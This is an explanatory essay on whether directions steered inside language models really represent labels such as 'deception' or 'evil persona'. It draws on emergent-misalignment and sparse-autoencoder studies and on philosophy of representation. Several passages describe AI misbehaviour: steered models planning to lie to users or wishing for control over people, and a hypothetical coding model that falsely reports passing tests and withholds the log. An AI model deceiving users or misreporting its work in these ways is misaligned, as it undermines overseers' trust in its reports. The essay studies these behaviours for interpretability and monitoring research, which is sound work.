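# Whether a direction steered inside a language model represents the concept it is labelled with

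## What is a labelled direction, and what does intervening on it show?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, the model passes the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for each token, called an *activation*, which is usually several thousand numbers long. While the model runs, researchers can pick a direction in the space of activations, push an activation along it or remove the activation's component along it, and see what the model then writes. A labelled direction is a direction together with the words someone has attached to it, such as "Golden Gate Bridge" or "sarcasm".

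Explanations of misbehaviour often rely on these labels. Typically, researchers turn down the direction labelled "X", see the bad behaviour go away, and conclude that the model behaved badly because of X. That conclusion follows only if "X" is the right label for the direction.

The main cases are "deception" directions, which supposedly track lying or concealment; an "evil persona" direction, which makes a model answer like a villain; and "reward seeking" directions, which supposedly track the pursuit of a high score from whatever grades the model. Finding any of these would be alarming, but in each case the same evidence might fit a less alarming label, such as "fiction about liars" or "cynical tone".

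### Concepts as overlapping directions

A direction is a vector v of length one. Researchers read it using the dot product v·h, which measures how far the activation h points along v. *Representational Capacity* (2026) gives an example in which activations have only three numbers, so [1, 0, 0] might stand for "cat" and [0, 1, 0] for some other concept. The linear representation hypothesis is the general idea that an activation is roughly a sum of concept directions, each scaled by how strongly its concept is present.

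A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, and language models appear to represent far more concepts than that. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that very small networks can fit in extra concepts by letting their directions overlap, which is known as superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of three concepts in a plane, represented by unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a dot product of −1/2. Each concept is read by taking the dot product of the activation with its vector. If only the first concept is present, with strength t, the readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and setting the negative readings to zero recovers the original strengths exactly. If all three concepts are present equally, the vectors add up to zero, and the activation is identical to one with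 no concepts present. The scheme works as long as few concepts are present at once.

When directions overlap, intervening on one also changes the readings on the others. In the same example, pushing the activation by α along the first direction lowers the readings on the other two by α/2. Real models have thousands of dimensions and most overlaps are much smaller, but an intervention can change the readings on many more directions. This picture is still a hypothesis, and *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) revises it to allow for concepts that need several dimensions, which no single direction can capture.

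### Where directions and their labels come from

Most directions come from one of two recipes. A *contrastive direction* needs a set P of prompts that show the concept and a set N of prompts that lack it:

v = (average activation on P) − (average activation on N)

Researchers may then rescale the result to length one. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists the common variants. Activation Addition uses a single pair of prompts, and Contrastive Activation Addition uses many. Inference-Time Intervention intervenes only on the attention heads (the parts of the model that move information between tokens) that best separate true from false answers. In all of these methods, researchers choose the label before they compute the direction. For example, they write honest and dishonest prompts and call the resulting direction "honesty", although, as *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points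 out, the two sets of prompts often also differ in length, syntax or answer format.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) works in the opposite order, directions first and names later. It is a second network, trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Each item, or *latent*, has an encoder vector eᵢ, which determines when the latent fires, and a decoder vector dᵢ, which the SAE adds to the sum when it does. For an activation x:

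fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here fᵢ(x) is how strongly latent i fires, ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, bᵢ and b are learned constants, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. Training penalises the gap between x and x̂. It also penalises total firing, which keeps most latents at zero on any given token.

*Scaling Monosemanticity*, by Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic, made named, safety-relevant latents widely known. They trained SAEs with up to 34 million latents on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model at the time. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. When they set a "Golden Gate Bridge" latent to ten times its highest observed value, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. When they set a "secrecy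 or discreetness" latent to five times its maximum, the model wrote out a plan to lie to the user.

Millions of latents are too many to label by hand, so a language model usually labels each one from the texts that activate it most strongly. Those texts are evidence about the encoder, but an intervention uses the decoder. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes the encoder as a detector and the decoder as a generator, and the equations don't guarantee that the same label fits both.

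### Three ways to intervene

*Steering* adds a multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes towards the direction and a negative α away from it. *Ablation* removes whatever component the activation has along v:

h′ = h − (v·h)v

The reading along v is then zero. Some experimenters instead set it to its average, because zero may be an unusual value.

*Clamping* holds one latent of an SAE at a chosen value c. Templeton and colleagues split the activation into the SAE's reconstruction and the leftover error, change the one latent inside the reconstruction, and add the error back untouched. Every other term cancels, which leaves

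x′ = x + (c − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ

So clamping is steering with a strength that adjusts to each token. Clamping to zero is milder than ablation by projection because it removes only latent i's contribution. Other latents whose decoder vectors overlap with dᵢ can still leave a component along dᵢ.

The strength of the intervention matters. Templeton and colleagues typically had to clamp latents outside the range they had observed in ordinary text to get interesting effects, and at around a hundred times the observed maximum, the model just repeated a single token. Many steering results therefore come from activations that the model might never produce on its own.

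### One intervention, from prompt to grade

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that give malicious answers to unrelated questions after extra training on something narrow, such as insecure code or bad car-maintenance advice. They looked for latents that were more active after this training and used them to steer the original, well-behaved model. The most effective was latent #10, which they named "toxic persona".

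In one of their examples, the user offers to grant the model one wish, whatever it costs. At GPT-4o's middle layer, the researchers add latent #10's decoder vector, multiplied by a strength α, to the activation of every token. The later layers process the altered activations, and the model wishes for unlimited control over the lives of all people. A second copy of GPT-4o grades the answer against a rubric that defines misalignment as malicious intent to harm or control humans, or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. The grades over 44 such prompts give a misalignment score. To set α, the researchers tried a range of values and kept the largest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent.

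Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, where the arithmetic is easier to follow. In Google's Gemma 3 27B, they steered latent 16410, automatically labelled "Harmful Jailbreak Persona", with α = 5200. (Scales differ between models; for Llama 3.1 8B they used values from 2 to 4.) They asked 8 questions and sampled 30 answers to each, 240 in all. GPT-4o-mini scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The steered model gave misaligned answers 62.08% of the time, or 149 out of 240, compared with zero without steering and 35% when the model was instead trained directly on harmful advice.

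To check whether steering with any latent would have had this effect, Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 latents per model, drawn at random from the same pool of latents that harmful training had shifted most. On the three smaller models, each latent's highest rate of coherent misalignment averaged between 0.06% and 0.20% for the random latents, and between 2.2% and 4.6% for those the researchers had picked by their labels. The labels evidently carried some information about what steering would do, but they were far from reliable, because only about a fifth of the hand-picked latents induced misalignment.

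### Effect, label and explanation

A newspaper might sum up such a result as "an evil persona inside the model makes it misbehave". That sentence runs together three claims:

- **Effect claim:** changing v changes behaviour B.
- **Label claim:** v represents concept C.
- **Explanation:** the model does B because of C.

The experiment directly tests only the effect claim. The steering formula contains h, α and v, but not the label, so renaming latent 16410 "pulp-fiction villain" would not change any of the 149 answers. In a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, three latents each raised misalignment above 30%. One is labelled "Megalomaniacal Declarations", another "Prescriptive Gender Morality", and the third brings out the rhetoric of mass mobilisation. Vetter and colleagues see the pursuit of power and control as common to most such latents, which suggests another possible name. The misalignment rate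 cannot be used to determine which of these names is right.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use causal inference to distinguish controlling a model's outputs from identifying what it represents. Steering establishes that the distribution of outputs varies with α, so v can be used to control them. The claim that the model represents the concept also requires v to correspond to a variable that the model's own computation uses for that concept. A direction that mixes several concepts, for instance, can steer well without meeting this requirement. They also annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. That figure depends on how causally one reads verbs like "encodes", and they blame unsettled terminology more than bad research.

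Some researchers treat steering as a test of the label. Templeton and colleagues named their latents from the texts that activated them, then steered in contexts where the latents had been inactive, and took the matching behaviour as compelling evidence for the names. Jørgensen and Hansen hold that successful steering would confirm a latent's "ground truth" label. The first position is reasonable, but the second is too strong. A label predicts what steering should produce, and a failed prediction counts against it. For example, *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that steering latents labelled as AI self-disclaimers switched one model into a contemplative voice and another into a collective "we". But a successful prediction counts only against rival labels that predicted something else. A model claiming to be the Golden Gate Bridge is therefore stronger evidence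 for a label than a model saying something nasty, because hardly any other label predicts the first and many predict the second.

The explanation requires still more evidence, because it concerns what the model does without intervention. Even a correctly labelled latent can be active when the model isn't misbehaving. Templeton and colleagues give the example of a latent for dangerous AI, which might fire while the model explains to a user that it is harmless. Adding v to a well-behaved model shows that v can produce B, but testing whether a misbehaving model relies on v requires removing v from that model. Vetter and colleagues steered against latent 16410 in versions of Gemma 3 that harmful training had made misaligned. Misalignment fell from 35% to 5.4% in the version trained on bad medical advice, but only from 25.4% to 16.3% in the one trained on bad legal advice. In two of the other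 models, steering against the latents that were best at inducing misalignment failed to remove it across domains.

Even a large drop in misalignment does not show that a direction's label explains the misalignment. Vetter and colleagues took the Gemma 2 model corrupted by harmful medical training and added a latent labelled "Polite uncertainty markers", which that training had suppressed. Misalignment fell from 27.5% to 1.25%. The reasoning that blames misalignment on an evil persona would also imply that this model turned malicious because it lacked polite hedging. Few people would believe that, yet the effect is as large as those that make persona explanations seem convincing. The persona explanation seems more plausible because of its label, but neither intervention tested whether the labels were correct.

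## What would make a direction represent the concept it is named after?

The label claim is that direction v represents concept C. Machine-learning researchers use "represents" loosely, often calling anything a network computes between input and output a representation. In that sense every direction trivially represents something, and it is hard to see how a label could be wrong. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes the philosopher Ramsey's complaint that the word has come to mean little more than "causally relevant to the processing". Philosophers of cognitive science have stricter standards for what counts as a representation, and several have recently adapted them to language models.

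### Information, use and error

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for saying that a network's activations represent a property of its inputs:

- **Information:** the activations carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

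Harding presents these as building blocks for a theory, rather than as necessary and sufficient conditions, and describes an experiment for each.

For information, the experiment is a probe, a separate classifier that researchers train to predict the property from the activations. A probe that succeeds on new examples shows that the activations h and the property Z share mutual information:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

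The information an activation h carries about a property Z is H(Z) − H(Z | h), the uncertainty about Z before seeing h minus the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose that half the prompts in a test set are deceptive, and that a latent labelled "deception" fires on 90% of those and on 10% of the honest ones. Knowing whether the latent fired reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47, so the latent carries 0.53 bits about deception. But if all the deceptive prompts are short stories and all the honest ones are news reports, it also carries 0.53 bits about whether a prompt is a short story. The label would be wrong if, within each genre, the latent fired equally often on honest and deceptive prompts.

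Carrying information about something is easy, so nobody treats it as enough to represent that thing. Yetman points out that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but a driver uses the map to find streets, so it represents streets and not ink.

Testing whether a model uses some information means removing it and checking whether performance gets worse in the expected way. In an example Harding borrows from a referee, a model has to continue "the man with the children", and puts 99% on "is" and 1% on "are". If removing information about singular and plural changes this to 50% each, the model was probably using that information. If the model instead puts 99% on "was" and 1% on "were", the removal has affected tense rather than number. For the "deception" latent, a suitable task is sorting scam emails from genuine ones. Clamping the latent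 to zero should make the model classify more scams as genuine, because zero means that deception is "absent" rather than "unknown". If the model gets worse at everything, or only becomes more cheerful in its writing, the label fails this test.

This test is harder than it sounds because the intervention must meet two conditions. It must leave other properties unchanged, such as tone or whether the text is fiction, and Harding suggests checking this with further probes and with random interventions of the same size. It must also remove the information in every form that later layers might plausibly use. If other directions carry the same information, clamping one latent may have no effect even though its label is right.

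Testing the third criterion requires a case where the latent is wrong. Suppose the latent activates on a sarcastic remark and the model warns the user about a lie. Experimenters could lower the latent to its usual value for sincere remarks. If the model then treats the remark as sarcasm, the latent had misrepresented sarcasm as deception. If such corrections never improve the model's responses, the label lacks this evidence.

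Relabelling the latent "deception or sarcasm" would avoid this test, because responding to sarcasm would no longer count as a mistake. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, concede that a description that fits every quirk is always more accurate. Calling something an error therefore means preferring a simpler description that fits slightly less well. They suggest this preference could be justified because simpler descriptions may predict better, or because the larger system may itself treat the response as a mistake and tend to correct it.

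Yetman drops misrepresentation altogether, on the grounds that the same representation can produce success or failure depending on what the system does with it. A driver who holds the map upside down gets reliably lost, but still has a map. That seems right as an account of what representations explain. It is less convincing as a reason to drop the criterion when the question is about labels, because a label that could never be wrong about an input would only be a name for whatever the latent fires on. (The notion of information matters here too. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that for the philosopher Dretske a state can only carry information that is true, so equating representation with information in his sense would rule out misrepresentation. Mutual information has no such consequence.)

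Yetman's other disagreement with Harding matters more for explaining misbehaviour. Harding's criteria are relative to a task, whereas Yetman requires a representation to support behaviour across all the tasks to which the feature is relevant. Researchers typically label a latent from texts that the model reads, then use the label to explain what the model does in conversation. Using the label this way requires the latent to represent the concept in Yetman's more general sense.

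### Standards borrowed from belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements for calling an internal state a belief, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. Two of them, coherence and uniformity, have no counterpart in Harding's list. Herrmann and Levinstein wrote the requirements for representations of truth, but all four can be adapted to "deception".

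*Accuracy*, which is close to Harding's information criterion, requires readings to be mostly right where the answers are known. Herrmann and Levinstein's own work shows that this can prove little. Azaria and Mitchell had used sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" to train probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had detected something that coincided with truth only in affirmative sentences. Even with a better dataset, "true" is hard to separate from "true and easy to verify online" or "true and believed by most Westerners".

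*Coherence* means that readings should stay similar when a sentence is rephrased and should be logically consistent. "The Greeks tricked the Trojans" and "the Trojans fell for a Greek trick" should get similar readings, and "the Greeks did not trick the Trojans" should get a lower one. A latent that responds only to the word "trick" would fail because it would give all three sentences similar readings.

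*Uniformity* means that the same direction should work across subjects. If the latent activates on scams and spy novels but not on a misleading chart in a company report, "deception" is too broad a label for it. The model may still track deception in charts in some other way, so a model can have a concept even when a particular direction doesn't represent it. Herrmann and Levinstein cite evidence from Marks and Tegmark that the direction separating true from false can differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities.

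*Use* resembles Harding's criterion but is harder to test, because the right behaviour depends on the rest of the model's state. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that true beliefs help a liar as much as an honest speaker. Similarly, a representation of deception would help a model both detect fraud and commit it.

### A variable inside the network

Causal abstraction, as formulated by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), tests a whole hypothesis about how the model gets from input to output, while the criteria so far each test one property. Researchers write down a simple algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones, and assign each variable to a part of the network. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm and making the matching change in the network always lead to matching results.

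Their worked example is a puzzle with two pairs of shapes. The answer is True if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (Y₁) and whether the second pair matches (Y₂), then checks whether Y₁ and Y₂ are equal. The test uses two runs of the network. The first is on triangle-triangle, square-square, for which the answer is True, and the second is on triangle-triangle, triangle-square. An *interchange intervention* copies the activations in the part of the network assigned to Y₂ from the second run into the first. In the algorithm, the same swap leaves Y₁ true and makes Y₂ false, so the answer becomes False. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps for which the network's answer agrees with the algorithm's.

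For a single direction v and two runs A and B, the swap is

h′ = h_A + (v·h_B − v·h_A)v

which gives run A the reading that v had in run B and leaves the rest of A's activation unchanged.

Suppose a coding model keeps track of whether it is misleading its user, and that when the user asks for evidence, it makes excuses if it is and provides the evidence if it isn't. The model reports that its tests passed in both run A, where they did, and run B, where they failed. In both runs the user then asks to see the log. If the "deception" latent carries the proposed variable, replacing its value in run A with its value from run B should make the model invent excuses for withholding a log that supports its report. If the model shows the log anyway, or starts writing about deception as a topic, then either the label or the hypothesised algorithm is wrong.

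Swapping readings between runs is a more demanding test than ordinary steering because it uses values the model actually produced, whereas steering can use values far outside the normal range. Geiger and colleagues describe an extreme case in which steering acts on activations that are the same for every input. Such a direction carries no information, so swapping its readings between runs would change nothing, yet pushing along it could still change the output. Ablation can indicate whether a model uses a concept but not how.

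Causal abstraction has its own weakness. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be aligned with any algorithm if the map between them can be arbitrarily complicated. They also found such maps in practice, reaching 100% interchange intervention accuracy on a task that requires picking out a sentence's indirect object. The language models they used had random weights, so the accuracy came from the map and not from anything the models had learned.

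The problem does not arise if researchers allow only linear maps, and a single direction is about as simple as a linear map can be. A good score for one direction is therefore informative, provided that the model encodes the concept linearly. But choosing the best of several million latents restores some of the flexibility that the restriction to linear maps removed, so researchers should compute the score on prompts they didn't use to choose the latent.

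### What the word "deception" leaves open

All of these tests need a definite property to test for, and "deception" isn't one. Consider five conversations:

- **Trojan horse:** a user asks for a summary of the story, and the model gives an accurate one.
- **Scam email:** a user pastes in an email and asks whether it is a scam. The model correctly replies that it is.
- **Con man:** a user asks the model to improvise a scene as a con man selling a bridge.
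- **Stock:** a shop instructs the model to tell customers that an item is in stock. The model does so, although the inventory it can see shows none.
- **Tests:** the model tells a user that its code passed the tests when it knows they failed, and nobody told it to.

In the first the model depicts deception, in the second it recognises someone else's, and in the third it plays a deceiver. Only in the last two does it deceive anyone, once under instruction and once without. Several labels could be shortened to "deception", and they predict different patterns of firing:

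| Full label | Trojan horse | Scam email | Con man | Stock | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception is a topic of the conversation | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Someone deceives someone, in fact or fiction | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The model writes something that conflicts with its information | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The model deceives its user | no | no | no | yes | yes |
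| The model deceives its user without instructions to | no | no | no | no | yes |

If a latent fires in the "tests" conversation, that is consistent with four of the five labels. According to *Case Study*, an online assessment of sparse-autoencoder features that gives few references for its verdicts, the cases where the latent should not fire are more informative, but researchers seldom check them. It proposes sarcasm, fiction and hypotheticals as contrasts, and lists more mundane explanations to rule out, such as "formal language plus negation". It also rightly points out that if someone named the latent after the texts that activate it most, its activity on those texts is no evidence for the name.

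Recognising deception and deceiving differ more than the table suggests. Yetman distinguishes representations that are supposed to match the world, as beliefs are, from those that are supposed to get the world to match them, as desires are, and claims to cover only the first kind. Harding's criteria likewise concern properties of inputs. Even if a latent passed every test so far, the results could therefore show only that the model registers deception when it occurs, including its own deception. Showing that a direction represents an *aim* to deceive would take different evidence. For example, the direction should be active before the model makes the false statement, and if something blocks one lie, the direction should lead the model to try another.

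"Evil" has the same ambiguities. A model can describe a massacre, recognise that a plan is cruel, voice a villain in a play, comply with a malicious request, or set out to harm someone. A content moderator needs the second ability, and a novelist needs the first three. The word also covers malice, indifference to harm, rule-breaking and a menacing tone, which don't always occur together. Dangerous medical advice, for example, can be given in a kindly tone. And because people disagree about what is evil, the labels for a probe have to come from somebody's moral judgements, so a probe that predicts them well might have found only what those annotators condemn.

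### A modest reading and a realist reading

On a modest reading, a label summarizes when a direction fires and what happens when someone changes it. "This is a deception latent" then means roughly that, in the tests so far, the latent has fired on deceptive text and raising it has made the model write deceptively. *Case Study* calls this reading operationalism. Herrmann and Levinstein lean partly this way, since they require a belief-like representation to be useful to the people studying the model as well as to play the right role inside it.

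The argument for the modest reading is that it fits the evidence researchers usually have and is enough for many purposes. An engineer who wants to flag suspicious conversations needs a latent that flags them reliably, but doesn't need to know whether the model has a concept of deception. Anyone who adopts the modest reading still has to give an accurate summary, state the range it covers, and describe firing and steering separately if they need different descriptions. The reading doesn't justify assuming that the label will hold for a new kind of prompt.

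On a realist reading, the label is true only if the model itself tracks deception, whether or not anybody finds the label useful. The philosopher Shea thinks many explanations in cognitive science rely on internal entities that have exploitable relations to the world, such as correlation, and that interact in internal processes that serve some function. Shea argues that learning and natural selection systematically produce such entities, so it wouldn't be surprising to find them in a trained network.

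The best argument for realism is generalisation. Yetman cites Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. After it was retrained on data missing a quarter of the game tree, 99.98% of its moves were legal when it was tested on ordinary games. It could hardly have done this from memorised sequences alone, which suggests that it represents the board. Similarly, if a "deception" latent found in English emails also fired on rigged experiments and on bluffs in Turkish, that would be hard to explain unless the model had picked out deception as such.

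Realists take on more risk in return. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a child who can tell whether two shapes match and whether two faces match. If the child can tell up arrows from down arrows but not whether two arrows match, then the internal state they had hoped to call "sameness" represents at best sameness within some narrower domain. If a deception direction failed in a comparable way, a realist would have to accept that it represents at best deception within some narrower domain. The realist also has to expect the direction to have effects at ordinary activation strengths, not only at ten times the maximum. Even if the direction met both conditions, whether the representation amounts to a concept would be a further question. Yetman argues that language models have representations but stays neutral on whether these amount to concepts.

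The modest reading should be the default for most labelled latents, because few have undergone the tests that the realist reading requires. But the claim that "the model lied because its deception representation was active" assumes the realist reading, so it needs evidence from those tests.

### Must there be one correct label?

Several labels can be right at different levels of detail, but the better label distinguishes the cases that activate a latent from those that don't. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues use a philosopher's example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. If the bird pecks at a crimson target, it is misleading to say that it pecked because the target was crimson, since it would also have pecked at scarlet. Similarly, if a latent responds to every false statement, including honest mistakes, "deception" is too narrow a label, even though every lie activates the latent.

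There may also be no suitable word for the property that a latent tracks. Harding expects that some of the properties experimenters need to control for will be "quite 'alien'" and hard to reduce to existing concepts, and the same could be true of this one. Training rewards a language model for predicting text, which gives it no particular reason to divide things up as English does. For instance, tracking whether a speaker's words conflict with what the rest of the text implies might help with prediction. A latent for that would fire on lies, irony, mistaken witnesses and unreliable narrators. The label "deception" would fit many of its strongest examples but would wrongly imply that it doesn't fire on mistaken witnesses.

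In such cases, a realist can hold that the latent represents something definite that people don't have a word for yet. On the modest reading, two labels that predict the same firing and the same effects are equally good, and we can choose whichever is more convenient. On both readings, though, some labels are better than others. For example, "deception" and "conflict between speaker and context" predict different results for the honest but mistaken witness, and an experimenter can run that prompt.

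## How does a wrong label turn a sound experiment into a wrong explanation?

The faulty inference has three lines:

1. Steering a model along direction v raises behaviour B.
2. Researchers call v "C".
3. Therefore C causes B in the model.

Line 1 can be true and carefully measured while line 3 is false. This can happen even if v carries C, because v may also carry something else that accounts for the whole effect. The label is then partly true, which makes the mistake harder to notice than if the label were entirely wrong.

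### A direction that is mostly malice

Suppose a model has a unit direction a for malice and another, b, for a provocative tone, and that the two are perpendicular. Researchers who know about neither compare villains' speeches with ordinary ones and end up with

v = 0.8a + 0.6b

This has length one, since 0.64 + 0.36 = 1. It lies closer to a than to b, so if they had to choose one word for it, "malice" would be the better choice. They want to explain why the model is hostile to users, and they have a score s for hostility. Unknown to them, the later layers produce hostility from tone alone:

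s = b·h

Because b·a = 0 and b·b = 1, steering changes the score to

b·(h + αv) = s + 0.6α

The malice component contributes nothing at any strength. For a push of size 10 in a model with 4,096-dimensional activations, the changes are:

| Push along | Malice reading | Tone reading | Hostility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| v | +8 | +6 | +6 |
| a alone | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| b alone | 0 | +10 | +10 |
| a random direction | about ±0.16 | about ±0.16 | about ±0.16 |

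The researchers can run only the first and last of these, since they don't have a or b. Their results look excellent, because hostility rises in exact proportion to α and the random-direction control does almost nothing. Increasing α doesn't separate malice from tone, because steering along v always adds both in the same ratio.

Ablation seems to confirm the label too. Take a rude but harmless answer with a tone reading of 10 and no malice, so h = 10b. Its reading along v is 6, and removing that component leaves

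10b − 6(0.8a + 0.6b) = 6.4b − 4.8a

The hostility score falls from 10 to 6.4. All the researchers' measurements are correct, but they would report that removing malice made the model less hostile, even though this answer contained no malice to begin with.

Now suppose the model writes a courteous letter to talk a pensioner out of their savings. The malice reading is 6 and, since politeness is the opposite of provocation, the tone reading is −8. If v is "malice", it should read high here, and ablating it should take the malice out of the letter. But

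v·h = 0.8 × 6 + 0.6 × (−8) = 0

The reading is zero, so ablation changes nothing and the model sends the same letter. The hostility score is −8, but if malice caused hostility, the malice behind the letter would have raised the score. These numbers are invented, but the confusion is a current problem in research on emergent misalignment, where "provocative" is an alternative to the label "evil persona".

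Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) give a general version of the argument in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. For small pushes, adding a steering vector v with strength α changes the model's next-token scores by roughly αJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of those scores with respect to the activation. If Jv₀ = 0 for some nonzero vector v₀, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect, and the outputs can't be used to tell them apart. They conclude that behaviour alone doesn't justify saying that a steering vector represents a concept, although the vector may still work well for steering.

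The algebra is right, but the paper's experiments support it less well than the paper suggests. The experiments added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits, such as politeness, in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. With ten random vectors per trait, the classifiers' scores moved by less than 0.2 standard deviations on average. The next-token scores moved much more. For truthfulness in Qwen, adding the perpendicular vector shifted them by 118 units, compared with 113 for the original steering. The added vectors therefore had effects that the classifiers' scores didn't reflect, and a component can look inert merely because of the score an experimenter chose. J also varies from prompt to prompt, so a component that does nothing on the tested prompts may matter on others.

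### The same mistake in medicine and social science

Philosophers and methodologists described this problem long before anyone steered a language model. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines (2004) use a made-up example in which total cholesterol combines LDL, which causes heart disease, and HDL, which prevents it. A person's total is "medium" if one kind is high and the other low. The probability of heart disease is 10% if a drug produces a medium total by raising HDL and lowering LDL, but 80% if it does so by lowering HDL and raising LDL. By their figures, the rate in the untreated population is about 48%, so "setting total cholesterol to medium" could prevent or cause a great deal of disease.

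They call such a manipulation ambiguous, because naming the target doesn't specify how the underlying causes change. A randomised trial of the first drug would correctly find that it prevents heart disease, but the researchers couldn't tell from the data that the result depended on how the drug had lowered the total.

The vector v specifies exactly what steering adds, but describing the intervention as "raising malice" is ambiguous. Suppose a second team uses different prompts and gets 0.8a − 0.6b. Both teams' directions have the same overlap with malice and raise the malice reading by 0.8α, but the first also raises hostility by 0.6α, while the second lowers it by the same amount. Even if each team kept replicating its own result, they would still disagree about what malice does.

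Ambiguity isn't always harmful. In a variant of the cholesterol example, Spirtes and Scheines let heart disease depend only on total cholesterol. Every way of reaching a "medium" total then gives a 30% probability of heart disease, and they call this effect determinate. Steering would have a similar result if many different "malice" directions, found with different prompts and methods, all changed hostility by the same amount. That would be much better evidence about malice than repeating the experiment any number of times with one vector.

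Social scientists usually call this a problem of construct validity. *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference* (Shadish, Cook and Campbell, 2002) separates two questions about an experiment. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment, whatever it was, caused the change in the outcome. Construct validity concerns whether the researchers have described the treatment, outcome, participants and setting correctly. For steering, the effect claim is a matter of internal validity, and the label claim is a matter of construct validity. Researchers can mislabel the cause of a real effect for years. In the early Hawthorne study, for example, researchers attributed certain effects to changes in lighting, and others later attributed them to the presence of obtrusive observers.

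Shadish and colleagues argue that an effect can be worth knowing even without correct labels, because it gives later researchers something to investigate. They are answering some critics who call such an effect worthless because it shows only that something caused something else. A steering effect can also be worth knowing without a correct label. An unnamed direction that reliably makes a model hostile, for example, is a good place to start looking for the cause of hostility.

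In *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference*, Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel (2025) explain why better experimental control doesn't solve the labelling problem. Any treatment combines active and inert ingredients. In their fictional example, a court sends half of its prospective jurors a plain reminder postcard and the other half a postcard threatening fines or imprisonment. Turnout is 10% higher among those who get the threat. But the threatening postcard also has more words, numerals and ink. Randomisation makes the two groups of people alike on average, but it can't separate the effect of the threat from that of the longer text, because everyone who receives one also receives the other.

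### What goes wrong afterwards

In the postcard example, the researchers conclude that "enforcement messages" increase turnout and repeat the trial in a richer county nearby. The postcard has no effect there, and they infer that affluence suppresses the effect of enforcement messages. That may be true, but they may also have misidentified what about the postcard increased turnout in the first trial. Similarly, researchers who found that their "malice" direction was inactive during a polite fraud could conclude that politeness suppresses malice. Researchers can keep a wrong label through many failed predictions by treating each failure as a discovery about the new setting.

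A wrong label also leads developers to fix the wrong thing. Developers who blame hostility on malice might spend months filtering cruelty out of the training data, but in the worked example, reducing malice to zero would not change the hostility score. They could also subtract v, see hostility fall, and wrongly announce that they had made the model less malicious in general. If they had removed v by ablation, the pensioner would still get the letter.

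Monitoring has the same weakness. An alarm that goes off when v reads above 5 would flag the rude but harmless answer, which reads 6, and miss the fraud, which reads 0.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Outcome, Different Readout*, found a comparable problem in real models. They had language models move through a text maze in which an unavoidable wind carried them onto a tile worth either +15 or −15 points. They obtained a direction by contrasting good and bad landings, and it could be labelled "valence", meaning how good or bad the outcome is for the model. In some runs a message announced the landing three steps before it happened, and in others the wind came without warning. After the wind, the model read the same statement of its score change in both cases.

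The earlier warning affected the readings, though it should have made no difference if the direction represented the value of the outcome. In Qwen3-4B, a direction computed from runs with a warning gave a good outcome a higher reading than a bad one 83% of the time in new runs with a warning, but only 58% of the time in runs without one, where chance is 50%. In a related test on edited transcripts, swapping a good announcement for a bad one, or the reverse, reversed the average difference in readings after the event, while swapping the sentence that reported the landing had little effect. Anyone using this direction to monitor how well things were going for the model would partly be measuring what it had been told several moves earlier.

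The label could also lead people to think the model is motivated by how good or bad it expects things to be. Steering along the valence direction changed 3.8% of the model's actions, while each of eight perpendicular pushes of the same size changed at most 1%. But the announcements themselves had much larger effects, with bad news changing about 41% of the actions before the wind arrived. When Li and colleagues removed the direction at the layer they had selected, the gap between the model's behaviour after good and bad news narrowed only from 0.313 to 0.303. The direction can influence actions, but there is little sign that the model ordinarily relies on it at that layer to respond to the news.

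Words such as "malice" and "deception" suggest a motive even more strongly. In the worked example, the same experiment could be reported as showing that malice makes a model hostile or that a provocative tone does. Readers who are told the cause is malice will reasonably wonder what else the model would do out of malice, and may decide not to trust it with anything. They would probably ask only for a change of style if told the cause was tone.

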